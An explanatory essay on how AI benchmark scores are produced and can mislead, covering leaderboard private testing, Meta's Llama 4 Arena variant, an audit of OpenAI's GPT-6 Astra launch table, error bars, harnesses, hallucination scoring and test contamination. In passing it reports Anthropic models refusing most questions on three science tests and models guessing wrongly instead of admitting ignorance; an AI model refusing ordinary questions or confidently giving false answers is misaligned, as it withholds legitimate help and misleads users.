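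How much a company gains from testing many variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants average 1,200 points, and report that testing 20 of them raises the best score by about 50 points, though elsewhere in the paper they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores are spread, which Singh's team had picked arbitrarily. LMArena puts the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests.

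The two sides measured slightly different things. A technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation in which a developer submits identical models, so only luck in the voting can separate them. Singh and colleagues assume that the variants differ in how much voters like them, as real ones do. LMArena doesn't deny that picking among such variants raises a developer's score. It considers this a good thing because the site is helping the developer find the model that people prefer.

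Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the ratings don't show that the copies differ. That is correct, but it means the gap between their ratings is due to chance, and a developer who can discard the lower rating benefits from that chance.

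LMArena's better argument is that a lucky rating doesn't last, because people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes pull the rating back towards its proper level. LMArena promised to mark a new model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. But a launch announcement quotes the rating on the first day, before those votes come in.

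Private testing also lets the developer see what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result might not hold for human voters, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model.

The two sides also disagree about access. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they believe that only some developers knew they could test several variants privately. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may test as many models as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised to state that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy was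 not very clear. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to go further by publishing every result and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

### The Llama 4 that users did not get

LMArena's defence depends on the developer releasing the variant that won. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place on the leaderboard, but people who tried it were confused because they found it worse than lower-ranked models. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats the likely explanation that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it gave to users.

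Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's results by reporting scores from an internal version, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. But *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results were fudged and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LMArena said only that it had helped Meta with testing before the release, as it had helped many other companies. LMArena's stated policy was to publish ratings only for publicly available models, and the Maverick entry does not seem to have complied.

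Using one variant of a model for the chat leaderboard and another for the mathematics test goes further than choosing the best five tests. In the example with A and B, every published score belongs to the model on sale. When a company mixes variants, each score may be accurate for the variant that earned it, but nobody can buy a single model that earned them all.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported that it had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of new and unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported the following January that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day o3 was unveiled. The arrangement attracted attention after a contractor for Epoch AI complained online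 that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about it.

*The Benchmark Trap* reports that the two companies had agreed only verbally that OpenAI would not train its newest model on the problems, and concludes that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong. Somebody has to pay for a good test, and paying for it doesn't make a score on it false. Models from a company that had not paid for the benchmark have since done well on it too. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 87.8% on a newer version of its hardest tier. This can't settle whether access to the problems inflated o3's 25%. The real fault was the secrecy, because it kept readers in December 2024 from knowing there was anything to question.

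### Auditing a launch table

FrontierMath also appears in the announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the system "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and gives its results in 40 rows, with 17 footnotes. That is enough detail for a reader to check which tests are missing, which rival models are included, whether all the models were tested under the same conditions, and who wrote each test.

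Of the 15 tests that Baack and colleagues found most popular in 2025, the table includes only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the others are old and probably saturated. Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and every other model in the table scores above 92%, so OpenAI had good reason to move on to harder tests.

The absence of GDPval, a benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, is harder to explain. The newsletter Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI had left it out of both the announcement and the system card. Buyers can usually infer little from a missing score, but GDPval is OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI was advertising Astra as "a step change in professional work". OpenAI may still have had an innocent reason, such as the cost of judging.

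The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, three Anthropic models and one Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Google model has scores in only eight rows, and 13 rows have no score for any Anthropic or Google model. Some scores are missing because, according to a footnote, Anthropic's two Fable models refused most of the questions in three science tests.

OpenAI's table doesn't include Meta. Astra has the table's highest score on the coding test DeepSWE, 74.1%, but Meta had reported 75.4%, according to the software company Vellum. Of the 27 rows with a score from another company, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five. One of those five is Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI therefore published some unfavorable scores, which a company showing only its five best results would have left out.

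**Conditions.** OpenAI notes under its table that scores are "the maximum at any effort". It can therefore run a test at each effort setting and report the highest result, which is another way to keep the best of several attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, this raised the score only slightly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, gives 98.6% at the maximum effort setting and 99.9% at a lower one. OpenAI's table gives 99.9%.

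The harness made far more difference. Astra scored 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping track of earlier reasoning, but 62.7% on the standard harness, which treats all models alike. Sol's 7.8% in the same row came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out, after the site had itself printed the comparison without the caveat. OpenAI discloses Astra's harness in a footnote but doesn't mention that Sol's was different.

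A fair comparison on the standard harness is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still about an eightfold improvement. OpenAI also knew that the other settings would help Sol. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that they raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public version of the games.

Some of the differences in conditions favour OpenAI, but for two tests the Fable scores come from a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which should help Anthropic if anything.

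At least 11 of the 40 rows come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI labels eight of them "internal" and describes a ninth, a test of recent software vulnerabilities, as internal in the text. The other two come from its test of how well a model finds details in long documents. Outsiders can't rerun an internal test, and sometimes can't tell what it consists of. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of items in the internal hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up.

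The announcement has six rows on safety and alignment. Baack and colleagues had found no benchmarks on that subject in the 2025 announcements. But only one of the six rows includes a rival's score, and OpenAI labels four of the six internal.

ARC Prize, an outside organization with ties to the AI industry, develops the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. It says five leading AI laboratories sponsor the benchmark's development. It has also set up an academic panel to audit its testing.

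OpenAI changed some of the scores after publishing them. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate on the hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and later returned to 87.8%. While the page showed the lower scores, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics looked about twice as large. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Some edits helped Anthropic, raising two of its models' scores on a health test by between one and two points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common and suggested that companies should say what they have changed.

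### What independent evaluators found

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for Astra six days after the launch. These can be compared with OpenAI's results, though the two companies used different harnesses and in some cases different versions of a test.

| Test | OpenAI's table: Astra / Sol | Independent result: Astra / Sol | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks by typed command) | 57.9% / 37.3% | 56–59% / 37–40% | Artificial Analysis |
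| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.1% / 72.7% | 68% / 72% | Artificial Analysis |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% / 18.1% | 69% / 60% | Artificial Analysis |
| Hallucination, on two different tests (lower is better) | 4.2% / 12.2% | 51% / 92% | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval (office work) | not shown | Astra about 45 rating points below Sol | Artificial Analysis |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% / 7.8% | 62.7% / 7.8%, standard harness | ARC Prize |

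On Terminal-Bench, the independent figures agree closely with OpenAI's. On DeepSWE, OpenAI reports Astra 1.4 points ahead of its predecessor, while Artificial Analysis reports it 4 points behind. A change of harness or a lucky run can create a small lead like OpenAI's more easily than a large one.

The two hallucination tests show a change in the same direction, but their figures differ widely. Artificial Analysis counts how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so its percentages leave out every question the model gets right. On that test, Astra still guessed about half the time when it should have admitted it didn't know. A reader who saw only OpenAI's 4.2% might think the problem was almost solved.

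On GDPval, the test that OpenAI left out, Astra did worse than the model it replaced. This result comes from Artificial Analysis's own adaptation of the test, so OpenAI might have got a different one. Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have been finishing too early. A buyer choosing a model for office work would have wanted to see the drop, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew of a bad score and hid it.

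Independent evaluators also have to choose tests. Artificial Analysis combines its results into an Intelligence Index. OpenAI's table includes the version current at launch, on which Astra scored 61.2 and its main rival, Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which the table omits, also scored higher than Astra, according to The Next Web. Less than a week after launch, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, which it said would prevent gaming. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the new version, so the change in tests eliminated a 4.5-point gap.

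## How a score was produced and how precise it is

Two evaluators can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores. A benchmark fixes the questions and the answer key but leaves many other decisions to whoever runs it, and launch tables include little detail about them. Some of these decisions change a score by a tenth of a point, others by more than 30 points.

### Settings that change the score

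The wording of the prompt matters a great deal when it tells the model how its work will be marked. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a prompt that tells the model not to change the software project's own tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model might rename a function as part of a sensible repair and adjust the tests to match. The harness marks the work with the original tests, which use the old name, so the repair would score zero even though it was sound.

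A score also depends on what the prompt includes before the question and how the answers are counted. Solved examples at the start of the prompt, like the five in MMLU's original procedure, show a model what form its answer should take. A harness can also collect many answers to each question and use the most common one. Google did this to get the 90.0% on MMLU that its chief executive presented as better than human experts. According to Google's technical report on Gemini, the model wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question, and the most common answer counted if enough of the 32 agreed. That score was above GPT-4's 86.4%, but GPT-4 was tested with five solved examples and a single answer. Under that procedure, Gemini scored 83.7%, below both GPT-4 and the experts.

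Taking a majority vote over several tries can raise or lower a model's score. If a question has two options and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of five tries will be right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

A more generous rule counts a question as solved if any of k tries succeeds. Researchers call this pass@k. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

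pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves a problem 60% of the time has a pass@4 of 97%. That is a reasonable thing to measure if something can check the answers cheaply. A programmer can run four versions of a program and keep the one that works. Someone who gets four different answers to a legal question is no better off unless they already know which is right.

The effort setting matters on some tests and hardly at all on others. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis measured 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting and 66% at the next one down, presumably because extra thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. More tool use doesn't guarantee a better result either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to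 Sol's 59%.

Evaluators also leave out items that won't run properly on their computers. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI drops 16. OpenAI left out 23 when it tested GPT-5, and Anthropic left out 11 when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later got all 500 working. The effect on scores is usually tiny. Without the 16 tasks Epoch drops, GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference could reach 3.2 points if a model solved every other task and none of the 16. A model that solved 75% of OpenAI's 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full set.

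Replacing a benchmark's questions affects scores far more than dropping a few. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in September, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 53. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again and gave the same model 57.

Many companies host models with downloadable weights, and they don't all run them equally well. A host can save money by storing the model's numbers at lower precision or by capping the length of answers, and some hosts have bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 of these services with the same models run by Artificial Analysis itself, and 24 were less accurate by more than chance would explain. A buyer who picks a model by its published score may therefore get lower accuracy from the cheapest host.

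### The harness

The harness combines many of these settings, so changing it can change a score a lot. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, changing the software through which a model works on the code, the environment in which the code runs, and the limits on how much text the model can read and write. Epoch then retested the most important models and found that their performance had improved "significantly". It gives no overall figure, and because it changed everything at once, nobody can tell which change mattered most. Its default chart now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. Anyone who compared a January score with a March one would have credited the models with gains that came from the new harness.

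The largest measured effect is the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC Prize's puzzle games. For coding, Artificial Analysis deals with the problem by scoring each model together with its harness. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 67 for Astra in OpenAI's Codex and 70 for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The 3-point gap could come from the models, the harnesses or both.

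Programmers use these models inside products such as Codex and Claude Code, so a score from the developer's own harness may be closer to what they will experience than a score from a plain one. A plain harness therefore isn't necessarily fairer. But a table is misleading when it compares one model's score on its best harness with another model's score on a plain one, as OpenAI's table did for the puzzle games.

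### How precise a score can be

Even with every setting fixed, a score depends on which questions happened to be on the test. A model that gets 90% on one set of mathematics problems might get 84% or 95% on another set of the same difficulty. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview 1,000 voters to learn about millions, so they report a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that AI evaluators report one too, but few benchmark papers do.

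The starting point is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The AIME mathematics contest has 30 problems a year, in two papers of 15. A model that solves 27 of them scores 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 79% to 101%. No model can score 101%, so this method is too crude for a short test with a high score. A perfect score makes the problem worse, because the standard error is then zero, which wrongly implies that the model would never make a mistake.

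The Wilson interval, a standard correction, avoids both problems. It tries out every possible true success rate and keeps those under which the observed score would not be surprising. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 27 out of 30, or 90%, the interval runs from about 74% to 97%. For a perfect 30, it runs from about 89% to 100%, so the two intervals overlap between 89% and 97%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and a model that answers 178 correctly also scores about 90%, but its interval is narrower, from about 85% to 93%. At a score of 90%, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 900 questions.

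The score is enough for a reader who only wants to know how well a model did on those 30 AIME problems. People choosing a model usually want to know how it will do on other problems, and for that they also need a confidence interval. Even the Wilson interval can be too narrow if questions come in groups, such as ten about the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong.

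### Why more runs are not more questions

Developers often run a short test many times and publish the average. This removes some of the luck, but usually not most of it. Suppose a model always solves 26 of the 30 AIME problems, always fails two, and has an even chance on the other two. Its expected score is 90%. The standard error of its average over K runs is

√((V + W/K) / n)

V measures how much the model's success rate varies from one question to another, and W measures how much its result on a single question varies from run to run. In this example V is 0.073 and W is 0.017. One run gives a standard error of 5.5 points, ten runs give 5.0, and a million runs would give 4.9. Extra runs give a better estimate of the model's success rate on the two questions where its results vary, but they don't show how it would do on a 31st question.

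Repeated runs are more useful when all the relevant comparisons use the same questions. Artificial Analysis was comparing hosts of the same model on a fixed set of questions, so it didn't need to account for how they would do on others. On its test of recall from long documents, it increased the runs per question from 10 to 25, and the average 95% interval shrank from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. It also switched to a better grading model, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

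A single run can be especially misleading if the benchmark turns a measurement into a pass or a fail. Luu's *Bad benchmarks and evals* criticises Senior SWE-Bench, a coding test that ran each model once per task. For full credit, a repair had to be less than twice as long as the reference solution. On one task the reference was 61 lines long, so the model GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines but would have failed with 122.

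### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, Miller recommends comparing their results question by question. Some questions are hard for every model, and a test with many of them lowers both scores without showing which model is better. This comparison cancels out that shared effect. People often check whether the two scores' confidence intervals overlap instead, which ignores how the models did on each question.

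Luu, making a different argument, cites results from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks that each model tries four times. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%, with standard errors of about 4.4 and 4.7 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 13-point gap between them has a margin of error of nearly 13 points, so GPT-5.5's lead is barely distinguishable from chance. This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty because it ignores the fact that each score averages four runs.

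The task-by-task results are much clearer. The models tied on 34 tasks, GPT-5.5 did better on 57 and Opus 4.8 did better on 22. If the models were equally good, GPT-5.5 would win 57 or more of the 79 tasks on which they differed less than once in a thousand times. So GPT-5.5 was better at tasks like these, though Luu considers the result meaningless for him because only about one of the tasks resembles anything he does.

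Launch tables never include task-by-task results, so readers have to use the cruder method. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor by 1.4 points on DeepSWE, which is less than two of the 113 tasks. With a lead that small, it is no surprise that Artificial Analysis found the older model ahead.

### Do independent runs confirm developers' numbers?

Developers control all these settings, which could make self-reported scores routinely too high. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, the best it had tested from each of eight developers.

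| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also looked for signs that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores, and found none.

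The statistical test was weak because Epoch's standard errors were too large for this comparison. They were 2 to 3.2 points, about what the formula gives for 198 questions, so they mostly reflect luck in which questions were on the test. That luck was the same for both sides, because the developers and Epoch used the same questions. A developer could have inflated its score by 4 points, and in some cases 6, without failing the test. The differences between the developers' scores and Epoch's are better evidence, and they suggest that any inflation was small. Of the seven scores that developers reported, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favour. This excludes Mistral, which had not reported a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed.

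The comparison largely rules out that these eight companies made up or heavily inflated their GPQA scores. It can't rule out that they trained on the questions, because a model that had seen them would do just as well when Epoch ran the test. It is also weak evidence about other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so a harness does little beyond passing on the question and reading the answer, while a test that involves tools and hundreds of steps leaves far more to adjust. Meta's GPQA figure for Llama 4 Maverick, which is also in the table, was respectable, but Meta still entered a different version of that model on Chatbot Arena.

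### Right on average or right every time

The value of a 99% score depends on how many times in a row a user needs the model to be right. If the model has a 99% chance of success on each try, independent of the others, its chance of getting 100 tries in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors occur at random. A model could also average 99% by always getting one kind of question wrong and everything else right. A company could manage that much more easily, because it could find out which questions the model fails and avoid using it for them.

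Google DeepMind published a test on 24 November 2026 that can help tell them apart. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, wrote 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. For one prompt, a model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The strictest measure gave a model credit for a group only if it answered all four variants correctly in all four runs. On that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%, the best reached 92.4%, and one of the smaller models scored 18.6%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Google's best model in third place.

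The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than random errors would produce. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independent of the others, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models' errors must therefore cluster in certain groups of prompts. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all wrong answers were on visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than on text. People who use these models only for text will probably find them more dependable than the headline figure suggests.

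The prompts are also an unusual sample of easy questions. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five existing models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam is therefore good for comparing models on known trouble spots, but its failure rates overstate how often models fail easy questions in general.

Models also vary in consistency on harder tasks. Artificial Analysis ran each of the 161 image tasks in VIALS-AA three times. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, getting 103 tasks right on all three runs. Many models solved a similar number of tasks at least once, but the top models were more likely to solve the same task every time.

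### Scores that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. If two models can each answer 60% of the questions on a test with four options per question, the one that guesses the rest will score about 70%, while the one that responds "I don't know" will score 60% and look worse in a launch table.

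Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tried to remove this incentive. Their test, which Artificial Analysis runs, has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models get no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A grading model marks 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. The main score is

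Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ (all questions)

A wrong answer now loses one point, the same amount a right answer gains, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is k points instead of one, the threshold becomes k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, for example, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

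The penalty changed the ranking. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in the original 2025 results, at 39%, but of the questions they didn't answer correctly, they gave wrong answers to 81% and 64% respectively, rather than declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues call this percentage the hallucination rate. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but guessed less, and came first with an index of 4.8. Most models scored below zero, so one that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. The researchers acknowledge this as a weakness of the measure.

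Accuracy has since risen a lot, but the trade-off remains. Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026 and published results for the new version in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Those results don't include the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, but the other two figures imply about 65%.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
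| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |

Opus answers the most questions correctly, so it would easily score highest of the three on a conventional test. It also gives a wrong answer to about 17 questions in every 100, compared with about 5 for Carbon and 2 for Argon. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon overtakes Opus once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half the credit for a right one, and Argon overtakes Opus once the penalty is about 1.1 times the credit. Opus is the better choice for a pub quiz, but either of the Google models is better for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

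Artificial Analysis scores the same answers with two rules that rank Opus and Argon differently. The Omniscience Index puts Opus 2 points above Argon. For its broader Intelligence Index, the company counts accuracy and the avoidance of hallucination separately and gives accuracy twice the weight. Under that formula, Argon gets 64 and Opus about 60.

A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy figure. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on one version of Artificial Analysis's list, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines to answer nearly every question. Each model's rate is also calculated on a different set of questions, which is smaller and harder for a model that knows more.

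Even allowing for that, OpenAI's newest models guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy and gives it a hallucination rate of 59%. When it doesn't know an obscure fact, it gives a wrong answer more often than it says it doesn't know. GPT-6 Astra's rate in October was 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on Humanity's First Exam, so it is unusually dependable on easy questions.

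## Whether the questions were unseen and the answers correct

Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond with the same questions and answer key as the developers, so its results couldn't show whether a model had seen the questions in training or whether the key was correct.

### How test items reach training data

Contamination can happen without cheating, because most benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. The questions appear in the benchmark's own files, in other datasets, and in blog posts and forum threads that discuss them. A paraphrase or translation can reveal a solution even if it shares no phrases with the original. Coding benchmarks can also leak through the software they draw on. The items in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects, so the original fixes and the release notes describing them are public.

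Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test items in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers published that data. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that does this by a different method. The researchers call this a semantic duplicate, a training example that teaches a model enough to solve the test item. They found at least one for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set.

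The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and almost any Python training data would include it. A language model also judged up to 500 candidates per item, so even rare false positives would add up. ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, is a clearer case. At least 49.5% of its test items appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training data, although the Olmo team had screened the data and reported a ZebraLogic score. The team has since fixed the error.

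Spiesberger and her co-authors then measured how duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it further on a small dataset) with copies or rewordings of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model hadn't seen, but stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related test. When the researchers diluted the duplicates to 4 items in 10,000, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

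They call this shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at the benchmark without getting better at the wider skill. The evidence that the wider skill didn't improve is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher produced larger gains, so some of the 20 points probably came from the worked reasoning rather than the duplicates.

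### Practice on the same kind of task

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without using its questions, much as a student can work through old exam papers without cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and doesn't regard it as malpractice. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to its training data, or choose the data that produces the best benchmark scores, as the Inria team did. The practice can still distort comparisons.

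Their evidence comes from 56 models released over several years. They tested each on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

The estimate assumes that models trained with less than a threshold amount of computing only guess, and that above the threshold accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computing. Models trained after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe this kind of practice in their reports, scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models that used the same amount of computing.

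The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions for each test and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

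To check this explanation, the researchers gave the practice to one group of older models but not to an identical group. The group that practised scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the gap between new and old models.

Another experiment helps distinguish practice at multiple choice from leaked questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text, without listing the options. Newer models had no lead under that method, but they did when the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does. A model that had memorised the questions should have done well either way, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

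This matters most to someone who wants to know whether developers are learning to build better models with the same amount of computing. A buyer may not care why a model is good at arithmetic problems, but few customers need a model that is good at answering multiple-choice questions. The adjustment is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because outsiders don't know how much computing went into them and often can't retrain them.

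### Looking for leaked items

Developers usually look for contamination by comparing training text with test items. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for 50-character stretches that matched test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) used a more thorough check, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meaning.

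A search for matching text misses most rewordings. Spiesberger and her co-authors reproduced filters described by several developers and ran them on semantic duplicates they had already found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Looser searches find more, but also produce doubtful matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a tool for approximate searches of very large text collections, lists 36 cases that only the approximate search flagged. At least one of them, a sentence about fractions having a numerator and a denominator, was manually classed as a shared template.

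Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they look for indirect signs that it contained the test questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

They started with a web search for 513 of the questions. They flagged a question if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences as well as the correct answer, and 13.8% met both conditions. This shows that those questions are online, but not that any model trained on them. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raises scores by about 4 points, but they didn't measure that. They multiplied accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4:

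0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.041

Another method is to hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it. Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options. Knowledge of the subject can lead a model to the right answer, but it is little help in reproducing the examiner's wording of a wrong one. The models other than DeepSeek-R1 restored the exact wording 17% of the time on average. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a regular series, but a rate of 17% suggests that some of these questions were in the models' training data.

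The study's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions triggered signs of memorisation, is much less convincing. It includes rough matches and a task in which the model fills in one missing word from the question, which a good reader can often do from context. Failure to recite a question also doesn't show that the model never saw it, since a model can learn from a question without being able to repeat it.

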